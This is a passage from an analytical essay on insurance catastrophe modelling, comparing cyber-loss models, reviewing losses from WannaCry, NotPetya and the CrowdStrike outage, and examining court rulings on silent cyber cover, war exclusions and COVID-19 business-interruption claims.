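| 200-year loss, Asia-Pacific ($ billion) | 8.9 | 2.3 | 5.1 |

CyberCube's 50-year loss is larger than Moody's 200-year loss. A loss of about $25 billion or more therefore has a 2% chance each year in CyberCube's model and less than 0.5% in Moody's, so at least one of them is wrong by a factor of two or more. The models' ranking also changes by region. Moody's modelled losses are the lowest worldwide but more than twice Cyence's in Asia-Pacific.

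The largest estimate is 3.7 times the smallest at the 50-year return period and 2.3 times the smallest at the 200-year return period. The models disagree more about the more frequent losses, which is surprising because experience can correct those estimates. Guy Carpenter attributes the differences to how many firms each simulated event hits and how often the events happen, and calls all the models "untested" against large catastrophes. Leaving out details such as policyholders' names or industries also changed some results by between −55% and +35% in a Gallagher Re test of five models, cited by Coalition.

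Between the 2023 and 2025 studies, the low end of the 200-year range rose by 29% and the high end by 37%, while premiums rose by only 19%. Guy Carpenter acknowledges that this may seem odd, given that the industry had not suffered a catastrophe. Its first explanation, that more large companies had bought more cover with relatively lower deductibles, is a good reason for modelled losses to rise faster than premiums. Its second, that recent attacks had shown that attackers were improving, may be right, but modellers could draw the same lesson from almost any year. A Guidewire product director wrote in the same study that each year without a major event "tells us something too", yet all the published revisions were upward.

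### WannaCry and NotPetya

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 infected more than 300,000 computer systems with ransomware that spread by itself, as a worm does. RMS said a few days later that it was too early to estimate the cost. By May 25, PropertyCasualty360's *Ransomware's good, bad and ugly impact on insurers* (2017) reported that several accounts considered the attack less harmful than it had seemed. That view was right. Insurers lost about $50 million to $60 million, according to Insurance Business' *The US$50 billion claim keeping insurers awake*, or at most about $200 for each infected system.

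Insurers avoided major losses from the WannaCry worm because few of the victims had cover, according to the rating agency AM Best, cited in Insurance Insider's *Market dodged major losses from WannaCry*. In PYMNTS's *AIG*, Mark Camillo of the insurer AIG credited a British researcher who quickly found and activated a kill switch, a feature of the program that stopped it from spreading. These conditions may not recur, since more firms now buy cyber insurance and the next worm may have no kill switch.

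NotPetya struck the following month. The attackers got in through popular Ukrainian accounting software and spread the malware through a known weakness in Windows. It then reached multinational companies with operations in Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk had to shut down systems, and Reckitt Benckiser, which makes Dettol, cut its sales forecast, according to the Daily Herald.

In 2017 Cyence estimated that NotPetya had cost the world economy $850 million, according to ITPro's *Cyber attacks could cost the global economy £40 billion*. Insurance Business later reported losses of more than $3 billion for the insurance industry alone, at least 3.5 times Cyence's estimate for the whole economy. Early estimates for the Northridge earthquake were too low by a similar or greater factor. *Economy shows resilience to recent cyber attacks*, by CyberCube executives Laux and Bole, gives a "total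 insurance impact" of $10 billion for NotPetya, but this is probably an estimate of the total economic damage.

Most of the insured loss from NotPetya fell on policies that insurers had not written with cyberattacks in mind. A model limited to cyber policies would have left out most of that loss, even if it had simulated the attack perfectly. PCS started its list of cyber catastrophes in 2018 with NotPetya, and counted losses under both kinds of policy.

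An interviewee told the Daily Herald in 2017 that an attack with WannaCry's reach and NotPetya's destructive force could cost cyber insurers about $2.5 billion, or a year's premiums. Later models produced higher estimates. In the 2019 Guy Carpenter and CyberCube study, the 200-year loss was more than six years' premiums.

### The ransomware wave of 2019 to 2021

Criminals then found that they could make money by attacking firms one at a time. Insurance Insider's *Perils and CyberAcuView launch US cyber industry loss index* reported in September 2023 that no single cyber event had cost the industry more than $500 million since CyberAcuView, an insurers' data company, began collecting data in 2019. Ransomware nevertheless pushed up insurers' loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums), and prices then rose too. *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton,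 2026) reports that the American loss ratio of 53% in 2025 was the highest since the ransomware wave, so the ratio must have been higher at the wave's peak.

Many separate ransomware losses can produce such a rise without a catastrophe. The average ransomware loss is $5.3 million, according to figures from the broker Willis in Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026). U.S. cyber premiums, including those paid to foreign insurers, came to about $9.46 billion in 2025. If insurers had to pay them in full, about 360 losses of average size would add 20 percentage points to the market's loss ratio. One company's ransomware loss has exceeded $500 million, as much as some estimates of insurers' total losses from the CrowdStrike outage.

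Catastrophe models were not designed to capture this. They simulate one failure that hits many firms, and insurers account for everyday claims separately. But claims from unconnected attacks can rise together when many criminals adopt the same profitable method. Insurers had made a similar mistake before COVID-19, when they treated cancellations of concerts and sports events as mostly independent.

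*Cyber Market Report 2024* (2024) argues that the reported loss ratio of 35.5% for 2023 could end up above 50%, because claims often grow by half or more after the year has closed. An insurer that used the early figure to judge whether losses had subsided might cut its prices too soon.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update that crashed more than eight million Windows machines. Airlines cancelled or delayed more than 7,000 flights. The failure was accidental, but it matched a scenario cyber modellers had long described, in which a failure at one supplier stops thousands of firms on several continents.

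The estimates below all date from the two weeks after the outage. The main sources are Artemis' *CyberCube estimates insured losses from CrowdStrike event at $400m to $1.5bn*; Insurance Journal's *Insured Losses From CrowdStrike Outage Could Reach $1.5B, CyberCube Says*; Day's *Coalition puts CrowdStrike industry loss at $960mn or under* (2024); and Guy Carpenter's *A Closer Look* (2024). Carrier Management (2024) reported the PCS figure.

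| By | Loss | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Parametrix, which insures outages | $540 million–$1.08 billion | Insured loss of Fortune 500 firms except Microsoft |
| CyberCube | $400 million–$1.5 billion | Standalone cyber policies worldwide |
| Coalition | Up to $960 million, possibly under $300 million | American cyber policies |
| Guy Carpenter | $300 million–$1 billion | Cyber insurance worldwide |
| PCS | At least $250 million | Cyber cover |
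| Cyence | $1–3 billion | Economic loss |

These ranges overlap, but the firms did not measure the same thing. Parametrix counted only the largest American companies. It put their direct losses at more than $5.4 billion and assumed that insurance would cover 10% to 20% of those losses. Cyence's estimate of the whole economic loss was lower than Parametrix's estimate for those companies alone, so the firms disagreed about the size of the damage, regardless of how much was insured.

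Insurers absorbed the loss from the CrowdStrike outage easily. A year later, people in the market called the financial effects negligible, according to Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on*, although Parametrix's chief executive had told S&P Global that insurers faced a "big loss". Beazley, which might have had to pay $80 million to $120 million, kept its profit forecast unchanged. But "negligible" could describe either $300 million or $1 billion, since even $1 billion was only about 6% of yearly premiums. A later list of cyber losses by Insurance Business still gives a range of several hundred million dollars to $1.5 billion, which is too wide to show whose estimate was best.

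CrowdStrike released a fix within about an hour. The broker Guy Carpenter says firms had restored 90% of systems within 12 hours, roughly as long as the waiting periods in many policies. Policyholders therefore bore most of the losses themselves. The broker estimates that the outage affected less than 1% of companies with cyber insurance.

Some vendors' event sets contained only deliberate attacks, and the accidents in the others didn't closely match the CrowdStrike outage. Guy Carpenter therefore took the nearest simulated events and adjusted them for the outage's length, the versions of Windows involved and CrowdStrike's market share. It then removed the costs that only an attack would cause, such as ransom payments, and kept the lost income. Because of these changes, the estimate is little evidence of whether the original models would have produced such a loss by themselves. Early the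 next year, the broker was still urging vendors to model accidental failures properly.

PERILS and CyberAcuView ran an index of American cyber losses that also covered only deliberate attacks. Investors and reinsurers used it in their contracts. PERILS (2024) announced that the index would include accidents from October 1, more than two months after the CrowdStrike outage. An insurer whose only protection depended on the index would have received nothing for the outage, however much it had cost.

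### Was it a 2-year event?

CyberCube also rated the outage as between a 1-in-2-year and a 1-in-6-year event in its model. Its loss estimate ranged from about 3% to 10% of yearly premiums, so the model implies a loss of 3% or more about every two years and 10% or more about every six. Anyone can check these rates within a working lifetime, unlike the rate of a 200-year loss.

Laux and Bole say CyberCube documented more than 100 events with catastrophic potential over about six years, or roughly one every three weeks. Only seven cost insurers at least 1% of cyber premiums, and one of those, NotPetya, cost them at least 10%. This record is consistent with a model that predicts a 10% loss about once every six years.

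The match is only weak evidence that the model's rates are right. CyberCube did the counting itself, as RMS did with terrorist plots. It also uses past events to validate its model, so the count is not independent evidence for the rates. A single loss in six years would also be unsurprising if the true return period were three years or 15 years.

The count of 100 also depends heavily on what CyberCube considered potentially catastrophic. If it included every serious weakness in popular software, it would be reassuring but not very surprising that security teams fixed nearly all of them in time. Laux and Bole conclude that the economy has been resilient and that far larger losses are plausible. Both conclusions fit the record, because the 93 or more harmless events can be read as evidence that defences work or that the world often comes close to disaster.

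Laux and Bole try to make the second case with NotPetya. They say it would have cost much more if the attackers had exploited a weakness with no available patch, aimed at Western companies, or hit a more heavily insured part of the American economy. CyberCube studied WannaCry in a similar way, along with SolarWinds, an attack through business software that also cost insurers little. Its study suggests that a few changes might be enough to turn an event people remember into a 100-year event. This is a good way to find scenarios missing from an event set, but estimating their rates also requires estimating how likely each change was. If three changes were independent and each had a one-in-ten chance, the chance of all three would be one in 1,000.

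Guy Carpenter estimated that a ransomware attack on a widely used operating system could cost insurers $600 million to $2 billion, about twice its estimate for the accidental CrowdStrike outage. The top of that range is a tenth of the lowest 200-year loss in the firm's later study. An attack would need to last much longer or hit many more firms to reach the models' most extreme losses.

### Several middling losses instead of one huge one

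In 2024, the broker Guy Carpenter suggested that insurers should worry less about a single enormous event and more about "Kitty Cats", its name for mid-sized catastrophes. It counted five in about 15 months from May 2023: the CrowdStrike outage, a theft of data through the file-transfer program MOVEit, attacks on the healthcare payments company Change Healthcare and the car-dealer software company CDK Global, and the Snowflake incident. It thought several such losses in one year could add more than 10 percentage points to the industry's loss ratio. It also said that cyber models had no ready-made scenarios for such events.

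Two of the five show that a list of affected organisations is not enough to estimate insurers' losses. MOVEit affected about 2,620 organisations and cost insurers $500 million by Guy Carpenter's preliminary estimate, or about $190,000 per organisation. The Change Healthcare attack affected about 63,000, but the preliminary estimate was $50 million, or roughly $800 per organisation. Many of those organisations may have had no cyber insurance, or policies that didn't cover a supplier's failure. A model that correctly identified the affected organisations could still have been wrong by a factor of more than 200 if it had used one attack's average loss to estimate the other's.

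Security software that prevents small losses may also make large ones more likely. CrowdStrike's software helps firms stop ordinary attacks partly through frequent automatic updates. CyberCube's *Five lessons from the CrowdStrike outage* points out that an insurer might therefore need to charge a firm that uses such tools less for everyday claims but more for catastrophes. Insurers that only give a discount for good security would leave out the higher charge for catastrophes.

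### Outages and AI in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, a ransomware attack on MUSE, software that airlines use to check in passengers, disrupted Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin airports. S&P Global (2025) quoted a description of the attack as the kind of event in which one supplier's outage produces small and medium-sized claims for dozens of insurers. It was unclear whether the airports had cyber insurance, or whether the disruption would have triggered it.

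A better comparison with CrowdStrike is the failure of Microsoft's Exchange Online email service on November 12, 2026, which lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes. Hinton (2026), in *Microsoft's Email Outage Outlasted Common Waiting Periods*, reports that a defective fix for the company's network gateway servers caused the outage, and that more than 80% of those servers had stopped responding at the worst point. Claims Journal's *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (2026) collected estimates of insured losses, the highest of which was seven times the lowest. Recamara (2026), in *Microsoft 365 outage loss estimates range from minimal to $700 million*, reports that some observers expected almost no loss.

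This outage lasted well beyond waiting periods of eight or 12 hours, so its claims could show how much those periods reduced insurers' losses from CrowdStrike. If the claims are small again, something else must be limiting them. It could be the need to prove lost income, since many firms can keep selling without email, or that some policies don't cover accidental failures. The highest estimate is about 5% of the $14.3 billion that the 2019 study projected for a long cloud outage, and the American market has more than tripled since then. But the outage does not refute that scenario, because losing email for a day is much less serious than going a week without the computers that run a business.

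AI has not yet become a separate cause of cyber claims, according to Willis figures reported by Insurance Journal in June 2026, but it has been making existing threats worse. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Allianz considers confirmed AI losses low but probably just "the tip of the iceberg", because most insurers don't record whether AI played a part. AI's role is especially hard to identify in attacks, because a ransomware claim looks much the same whether or not the criminal used AI to write the code. Insurers may therefore see AI's effect only as a rise in ordinary claims.

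*CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map* (Hinton, 2026) describes CyberCube's 2026 framework, a grid of six families of AI events and 11 types of insurance. CyberCube left every cell blank so that each insurer can mark what its own policies would cover. Before NotPetya, insurers had not done this for cyberattacks. To model losses, insurers also need to know how often AI will help someone break into thousands of firms.

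### Do the models overstate the extremes?

The best argument that commercial models overstate extreme losses comes from the insurers' own worst-case exercise. Georgiou says the group chose extreme assumptions, close to the upper limit of what it thought technically possible. The resulting loss was more than twice a year's premiums, roughly the size of the extreme losses in commercial models. CyberCube's 200-year loss is 2.75 times premiums. If the group was right about the limit, CyberCube's model gives a 0.5% yearly chance to a loss that is barely possible. However, the group simulated only malware, and its limit relied on expert judgement as much as CyberCube's rates do.

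In Willis's claims data, attacks that came through a supplier made up 42% of ransomware notifications but only 5% of the costs. Willis still regards a single supplier's failure as a critical concern. Most of these incidents were small, so their low average cost doesn't rule out a rare, large loss.

Those who still expect a large event can argue that too little time has passed to have seen one. The chance of a loss of about $25 billion or more in any ten years is about 18% in CyberCube's model and less than 5% in Moody's, so ten years without one is the likely outcome under both. The insured market is also growing. The number of American policies rose 33% in 2025, so more victims would have cover in a repeat of WannaCry than did in 2017.

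Swiss Re's research institute concluded in September 2026 that extreme cyber losses exceed what private insurers can carry (Hinton 2026, in *Swiss Re*). Georgiou's group, which included another of the world's largest reinsurers, had earlier found that the market would survive even the group's worst malware scenario. The two may have considered different events. Swiss Re defines a systemic risk partly as one that exceeds private capacity, whereas Georgiou's group calculated a loss and compared it with premiums and policy limits. Only the group's approach gives a figure that can be checked against a future attack.

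## Why did NotPetya and COVID-19 claims fall on policies that no one had priced for them?

The policies under which insurers paid for NotPetya and pandemic closures covered more than insurers had charged for. Some of this was silent cover, meaning that the policy did not mention the peril. Other policies did mention computer damage or infectious disease, but the insurers had apparently not expected either to affect so many places at once.

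### How an all-risks policy takes in a new peril

An all-risks property policy covers any physical loss or damage that it doesn't exclude. The New Jersey Appellate Division's *Merck & Co., Inc. vs. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023) explains that the policyholder must first show that the loss fits the policy's basic terms, and the insurer must then prove that an exclusion applies. The state's courts read exclusions narrowly and resolve ambiguities in the policyholder's favour. The policy therefore covers a peril that nobody had thought of when the insurer wrote the policy, and the premium includes nothing for that peril because nobody had modelled it.

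Past claims gave insurers little reason to worry about computer attacks. Verisk's July 2019 paper *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?* lists 12 attacks since 1999 that each did at least $500 million of economic damage. Only WannaCry and NotPetya directly cost insurers a meaningful amount. By Verisk's figures, the Mydoom worm of 2004 did $38 billion of damage, almost four times as much as NotPetya. An underwriter who relied on past claims in 2016, as General Re once had for terrorism, would have concluded that worms were not a problem for property insurers.

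About 85% of NotPetya's insured loss of more than $3 billion fell on property policies that PCS classed as "non-affirmative", its term for silent cover. Two companies' losses made up more than 80% of the total. Without them, Verisk says, NotPetya would have cost insurers about as much as a particularly bad hailstorm in a single state.

### Merck and the war exclusion

Verisk doesn't name the two companies, but one was almost certainly the drug maker Merck. NotPetya infected about 10,000 of Merck's computers within 90 seconds and eventually more than 40,000. Merck claimed $1.4 billion, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Is a Russian Cyber Attack an Excluded Act of War* (2022). Merck's 26 all-risks property policies together covered up to $1.75 billion of losses above a $150 million deductible.

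Merck's policies explicitly covered some computer-related losses, but that does not guarantee that anyone had estimated what those losses could cost. The policies defined physical damage to include "destruction, distortion or corruption of any computer data", and a separate clause covered income lost when a malicious act stopped Merck's equipment from working. If PCS counted Merck's loss as non-affirmative, it was presumably because these were property policies rather than cyber policies.

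Most of the insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded loss from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or its agents. Their consultant, Kroll, had concluded that people working for Russia were very likely behind the attack. The insurers conceded that "warlike" might not describe NotPetya, but argued that "hostile" covered any government action that showed ill will or a desire to harm.

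The trial judge rejected this argument in December 2021. He pointed out that cyberattacks had become more common but the insurers had not changed the exclusion, so Merck could expect it to apply only to traditional warfare. *Merck prevails on war clause appeal* (2023), by the London law firm DAC Beachcroft, called the judgment "sparsely reasoned".

The appeal judges gave fuller reasons when they upheld the result in May 2023. They held that the exclusion required military action, whereas the attackers had used a civilian accounting program to reach civilian customers. They also reviewed how courts had applied similar exclusions. One court had allowed an insurer to refuse payment for a milk plant near Saigon that burned down after a military flare landed on it. Another had made insurers pay for an airliner that hijackers destroyed, because the insurers could not prove that any exclusion applied.

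By then the other insurers had settled, and only eight were still disputing about $699 million, just under 40% of Merck's cover. The eight took the case to the Supreme Court of New Jersey, but both sides agreed to end it in January 2024, according to the court's order in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2024). A similar dispute between the food company Mondelez and the insurer Zurich also ended in a settlement.

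Merck's victory was limited. The appeal judges declined to say which cyberattacks the exclusion might cover, and a court outside New Jersey could read the same words differently.

### The virus exclusion of 2006

Insurers usually sell business interruption cover as an addition to property insurance, and it usually pays only after physical damage. OECD's *Responding to the COVID-19 and pandemic protection gap in insurance* estimates that a month of strict confinement cost businesses in 28 countries $1.7 trillion in revenue. That is almost 40 times the $44 billion that Howden estimated insurers lost worldwide on non-life claims over the whole pandemic. (Revenue overstates what insurance could have covered, because a closed business also saves some costs.)

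American insurers knew such claims were possible long before COVID-19. In July 2006, ISO, which drafts standard policy wording, filed an exclusion for loss caused by "any virus, bacterium or other microorganism" that can make people ill. The exclusion applied to property damage, lost income and closures ordered by the authorities. RMS finished its influenza model the same year, but it modelled deaths, and the industry still had no model for losses from closures.

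ISO gave its reasons for the virus exclusion in a circular to insurers, *New Endorsements Filed to Address Exclusion of Loss Due to Virus* (Podoshen, 2006). Policies already excluded pollution, including contamination, but some courts read pollution exclusions narrowly. ISO wrote that property policies "have not been a source of recovery" for losses from disease-causing agents, but that a pandemic could lead policyholders to try to claim for them.

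In a brief to California's highest court, California Pizza Kitchen (2023) said instead that ISO had created the exclusion in response to insurers' losses from SARS. The circular lists SARS only as one example of a contaminant, along with influenza, anthrax and others. The timing fits this account, but the circular contradicts the claim that insurers had already been paying for such losses. A policyholder could still treat the exclusion as an admission that policies without it might cover losses from a virus.

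Insurers did not have to use ISO's wording. Where a policy had no virus exclusion, the dispute was mainly about whether a closure counted as physical loss or damage. Anderson Kill (2023), a law firm that represents policyholders, points to rulings from before the pandemic that policies covered losses from fumes and bacteria where there was no structural damage.

Regulators who checked policies in 2020 found few that clearly covered the pandemic. According to the OECD, the French regulator found that 2.6% of policyholders had explicit cover and another 4.1% had ambiguous wording. Court rulings alone could therefore have raised the covered share from 2.6% to 6.7%, and an epidemiological model could not have narrowed that range.

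### The British test case

British insurers had sold some business interruption cover that did not require physical damage. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how insurers treat customers, asked the courts to interpret 28 clauses in 21 sample policies, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd v Financial Conduct Authority and others* (2021). In September 2020 the High Court found that 12 of the 21 policies provided some cover in principle, according to JD Supra's *A New Approach to Causation*. The Supreme Court widened the cover in January 2021.

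The table combines summaries by the OECD and two groups of barristers, 36 Group (*Supreme Court Judgment on FCA'S Business Interruption Insurance Test Case*, 2021) and St John's Chambers (*FCA v Arch Insurance Note*, 2021).

| Clause | What it covers or does | Supreme Court's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | Losses from a notifiable disease within a set distance | At least one case of COVID-19 within the distance was needed |
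| Prevention of access | Losses when a public authority prevents access to premises or their use | An official instruction could count as a restriction, but each condition in the clause had to lead to the next |
| Hybrid | Losses that involve both disease and restrictions | The same approach, with up to four linked conditions in one insurer's wording |
| Trends | Adjusts the payment to what the business would otherwise have earned | Insurers generally could not use it to reduce payments because of the pandemic's wider effects |

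The hardest question was what counted as a cause. The government closed pubs because of COVID-19 cases all over the country, so it would have closed a pub with one case nearby even without that case. If the owner had to show that the loss would not have happened but for the local case, the claim would fail, and so would almost every other pub's. The court decided that policyholders did not have to pass this "but for" test.

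The distance limit in a disease clause suggests that insurers had a local outbreak in mind, such as food poisoning at a hotel. These clauses explicitly covered disease, but one national event could trigger them everywhere, as happened with event cancellation policies. The FCA said after the ruling that insurers would have to pay many thousands of policyholders.

Courts in other countries also ruled against insurers that had disputed cover. An Irish court ruled for four pub owners, and South African insurers began paying after rulings there. In Australia, many exclusions listed diseases by referring to the Quarantine Act of 1908, which Parliament had since repealed. In November 2020, a New South Wales appeal court held that these exclusions did not apply to COVID-19. The OECD reports that some Australian insurers then set aside more money for claims and considered raising capital.

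### Furlough payments and the remaining British claims

The ruling on causation later helped insurers. During the pandemic, the British government's furlough scheme covered much of the wages of employees whom businesses had told to stop working. Most policies reduce a claim by any costs the business saves because of the insured event. Insurers argued that if a hotel lost £1 million of revenue but the scheme covered £300,000 of its wages, they owed the hotel at most £700,000.

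Insurers deducted about £1 billion from claims for furlough payments, according to the barristers' chambers 3VB in *Supreme Court Judgment in Business Interruption Insurance Appeal* (2026). In April 2026 the UK Supreme Court unanimously ruled in the insurers' favour. The hotels and racecourses that appealed had argued that they would have received the payments whether or not COVID-19 had occurred nearby. *Gatwick Investment Ltd and others v Liberty Mutual Insurance Europe SE* (2026) explains that this argument relied on the "but for" test, which policyholders had needed the court to reject in 2021 to have a claim at all. A modeller estimating British claims in advance would have had to predict the closures, the wage scheme and both rulings.

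Many British claims are still unresolved. Stewarts' *Covid-19 business interruption insurance claims continue to rise*, written nearly six years after the pandemic began, counts 140 court claims in England and Wales, 65% of them still active. Seven settled in 2025. Insurers have continued to win some cases since. Law360's *Aviva Not Liable For Oxford Colleges' COVID Losses* reports that a judge rejected a £62 million claim by a group of Oxford colleges in autumn 2026.

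An Australian federal appeal court ended the last two COVID-19 business interruption class actions in August 2026, according to *Full Federal Court ends QBE and Lloyd's COVID business interruption class actions* (Romero, 2026). Policyholders now have to use the insurers' own claims processes.

### American courts mostly side with insurers

American businesses had filed about 2,227 suits over COVID-19 cover by the end of February 2022, including 1,974 about business interruption, according to Hinshaw & Culbertson's *COVID-19 Coverage Litigation*. InsuranceNewsNet's *Insurers (mostly) successful on COVID-19 business interruption lawsuits* reported that the total later levelled off at just under 2,500.

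Insurers won most of the early rulings. JD Supra's *COVID-19 Business Interruption Coverage Litigation* reports that by mid-December 2021 they had won over 95% of 570 federal rulings on motions to dismiss, but only about 76% of 176 state rulings. Defeating such a motion only lets a policyholder's case continue. Law360's *COVID-19 Map* later counted 515 federal suits that judges had dismissed, another 130 that insurers won on other motions and 237 that policyholders dropped.

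Insurers mainly argued that neither a virus nor a closure order physically damages property. Massachusetts's highest court, the first state supreme court to rule, agreed with them in 2022. Eight more followed that year, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Biggest COVID-19 Business Interruption Rulings of 2022* (2023). California's highest court ruled unanimously for insurers twice in 2024. In the second case, a restaurant's policy covered viruses carried by water or windstorms but not the shutdown, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Court rules insurance doesn't cover restaurant's COVID-related business losses* (2024).

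Two state supreme courts sided with policyholders. Vermont's court voted 3 to 2 to let a shipbuilder try to prove that the virus had physically damaged its property, according to United Policyholders' *Vermont high court first to rule in policyholders' favor in COVID litigation*. In December 2024, North Carolina's court went further and held that restaurant owners could reasonably expect "direct physical loss" to include losing the use of their premises under government orders.

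The North Carolina ruling will probably cost insurers little. Robinson Cole's *COVID-19 Business Interruption Cases Reach the End of the Road* (2025) points out that policies there usually give customers only two or three years to sue. On the day of the ruling, the same court enforced a contamination exclusion in another COVID-19 case.

The ruling came too late for the restaurant chain Golden Corral, which had lost in a North Carolina federal court in 2021. It argued that its circumstances were very similar to those of the winning restaurants. Rabb (2026) reported in *Despite 2024 Ruling, Appeals Court Won't Budge in Golden Corral COVID Case* that a federal appeals court refused in July 2026 to reopen the case, on the grounds that final judgments should stay final except in extraordinary circumstances. If the claims were as similar as Golden Corral said, the result depended on which court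 ruled and when.

An appeals court has also overturned policyholders' only jury victory. Baylor had persuaded a Texas jury that the virus was on its property and had caused tens of millions of dollars of losses, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Judges Wipe Out Business Interruption Policyholders' First (And Only) COVID Win* (2026). Some suits continue. Mediation between four businesses in Durham, North Carolina, and their insurer failed in September 2026, according to Law360's *Mealey's Emerging Insurance Disputes* (2026).

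### Legal uncertainty in a catastrophe model

Suppose a model includes a once-in-100-years event that does $10 billion of damage, and lawyers think there is a 30% chance that a court would make insurers pay for all of it. The expected insured loss from the event is $3 billion, but the actual insured loss would be either zero or $10 billion.

A modeller could enter the $3 billion average as the loss or keep the two outcomes separate. If this were the only event in the model, the results would be:

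| | Average entered as the loss | Two outcomes kept separate |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual loss | $30 million | $30 million |
| 200-year loss | $3 billion | 0 |
| 500-year loss | $3 billion | $10 billion |

The $3 billion average is good enough for setting a premium but misleading for deciding how much capital to hold. A $10 billion loss requires both the event and the ruling, so its yearly chance is 1% × 30%, or 0.3%, which makes it roughly a 1-in-333-year loss. An insurer that used the average would hold $3 billion for an event that would cost it either $10 billion or nothing.

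Selling more policies would not solve the problem, because one ruling can decide the claims on all policies that use the same wording. If courts instead decided each claim independently, the total for 1,000 policies that each covered $10 million of the damage would almost always fall between $2.6 billion and $3.4 billion.

Real disputes have more than two outcomes. Merck's insurers settled at different times, the High Court found cover in 12 of 21 British policies, and American results varied by state. A modeller could group policies by wording and jurisdiction and give each group its own probability of cover, while allowing for courts influencing one another. Those probabilities are hard to choose. Before Merck's case, for example, nobody had litigated its exclusion over a cyberattack, so there were no earlier results to count.

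American insurers' long run of court wins is now good evidence of how most state courts read "direct physical loss" in a pandemic, but much weaker evidence of how courts will treat the next new peril. Insurers also rewrite their policies after a costly ruling, so the wording a court has just interpreted may no longer be in use when the next event happens.

### Stating or excluding the cover

Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, responded to silent cyber cover by requiring its insurers to state whether their policies cover cyber losses. It has also required exclusions for some state-backed attacks. The American industry made similar changes. PropertyCasualty360's *ISO Commercial Property and Businessowners Mandatory Cyber Incident Exclusion Endorsements Analysis* (2020) describes standard exclusions that take cyber incidents out of property policies. For example, a policy might still cover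 vandalism of a laptop in a car, but not a cyberattack on the laptop. One version lets the insurer restore some cyber cover, up to a limit for each event and each year.

These limits help modellers by replacing uncertain policy wording with a dollar amount. Since 2020, insurers have also added communicable disease exclusions to many property policies, for the same purpose as ISO's 2006 exclusion.

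The exclusions clearly reduce the insured share of a loss, but their effect on the harm itself is much less clear. If every non-affirmative property policy had excluded cyberattacks in 2017, NotPetya's insured loss would have been about $450 million instead of more than $3 billion, but Merck's computers would still have stopped working. Anyone who compared insured losses before and after insurers added the exclusions could mistake a transfer of losses to policyholders for a drop in risk.

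An exclusion might indirectly reduce the harm by leading a company to buy cyber insurance from an insurer that demanded better security. A restaurant owner has no similar way to prevent a pandemic. A policy introduced in 2018 for losses from epidemics had almost no buyers, according to the OECD. In February 2020, ISO wrote two optional additions to business interruption policies, one of which covered some closures ordered because of the coronavirus, according to Verisk. By then the outbreak had begun, and insurers had little reason to offer that coverage cheaply.

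Exclusions protect insurers' ability to pay other claims. In 2020, legislators in eight American states and the District of Columbia proposed bills that might have made insurers pay for COVID-19 closures despite their exclusions. The OECD warned that such payments could far exceed the industry's surplus capital. Legislators had abandoned some of the bills by then, but even a clear exclusion carries some political risk that legislators will override it, which a model built from policy wording would miss.

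### Clauses that courts have yet to test

To rely on an exclusion for state-backed attacks, an insurer would have to prove who was responsible. The two sides in Merck's case disagreed about who was behind NotPetya, and the trial judge did not need to decide. It is unclear whether Kroll's finding that Russia was "very likely" responsible would have been enough. A court would also have to decide how much weight to give a government's accusation, and insurers might wait years for a government to make one.

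Insurers were proposing new war exclusions within weeks of the Merck appeal, according to K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023). Lawyers for both sides said in *Merck's War Exclusion Appeal Win May Shift Policy Language* (Gross, 2023) that the ruling could significantly change policy wording. Adding the word "cyber" would answer the trial judge's complaint that insurers had not updated the old language, but it would not settle what happens when criminals work with a government's approval but not on its orders.

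Rewriting property policies also leaves other kinds of insurance unchanged. In 2019, shareholders sued over NotPetya's effect on TNT Express, a FedEx subsidiary. Directors' liability insurance can cover such suits, and insurers may not have considered cyberattacks when they wrote it. Verisk put the economic impact on FedEx at about $1 billion and calculated that an insured loss of that size would raise NotPetya's total insured loss by more than 30%, two years after the attack. Disputes over silent cyber cover are still common, according to Mealey's Litigation Report's *2025 Key Insurance Decisions, Trends and Developments* (2026), although COVID-19 business interruption claims have waned.

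## How much can a short loss history tell us about a rare-event model?

RMS released its terrorism model in 2002, so users can compare it with almost 25 years of outcomes. That is long enough to reject a claim that catastrophes happen every few years, but far too short to check the rate of a 1-in-200-year loss.

### Twenty-five years without an event

Suppose that events follow a Poisson process with a constant yearly rate. Then:

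Chance of no event in n years = e^(−rate × n)

The usual upper bound on the rate is the value that would make such a quiet run only 5% likely. Since e^(−3) is almost exactly 5%, that value is 3/n for n quiet years. After 25 quiet years, the bound is 3/25, or 12% a year. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged doctors to remember this formula, called the rule of three, whenever a study reports no complications. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations could still have a true death rate of 3%.

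The same equation gives the chance of a quiet run at any rate.

| True return period | Chance of no event in 25 years | Chance of exactly one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 8% | 21% |
| 25 years | 37% | 37% |
| 100 years | 78% | 19% |
| 200 years | 88% | 11% |

Twenty-five years without an event are therefore fairly good evidence against a 1-in-10-year rate. They favour 1-in-100 over 1-in-25 by only 2.1 to 1 (78% divided by 37%), so someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should now put about 68% on the lower rate. They barely help distinguish 1-in-100 from 1-in-200. Establishing that a rate is no higher than 1 in 200 takes about 600 event-free years.

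With so little data, an estimate of how often a rare event occurs depends heavily on what the analyst believed beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, examines how to include such beliefs when no events have been observed. Prior beliefs also matter when a rare event does happen. A 1-in-200-year event has a 12% chance of occurring at least once in 25 years, so a single occurrence in that time does not refute the model, although it favours a 1-in-25-year rate by 3.3 to 1.

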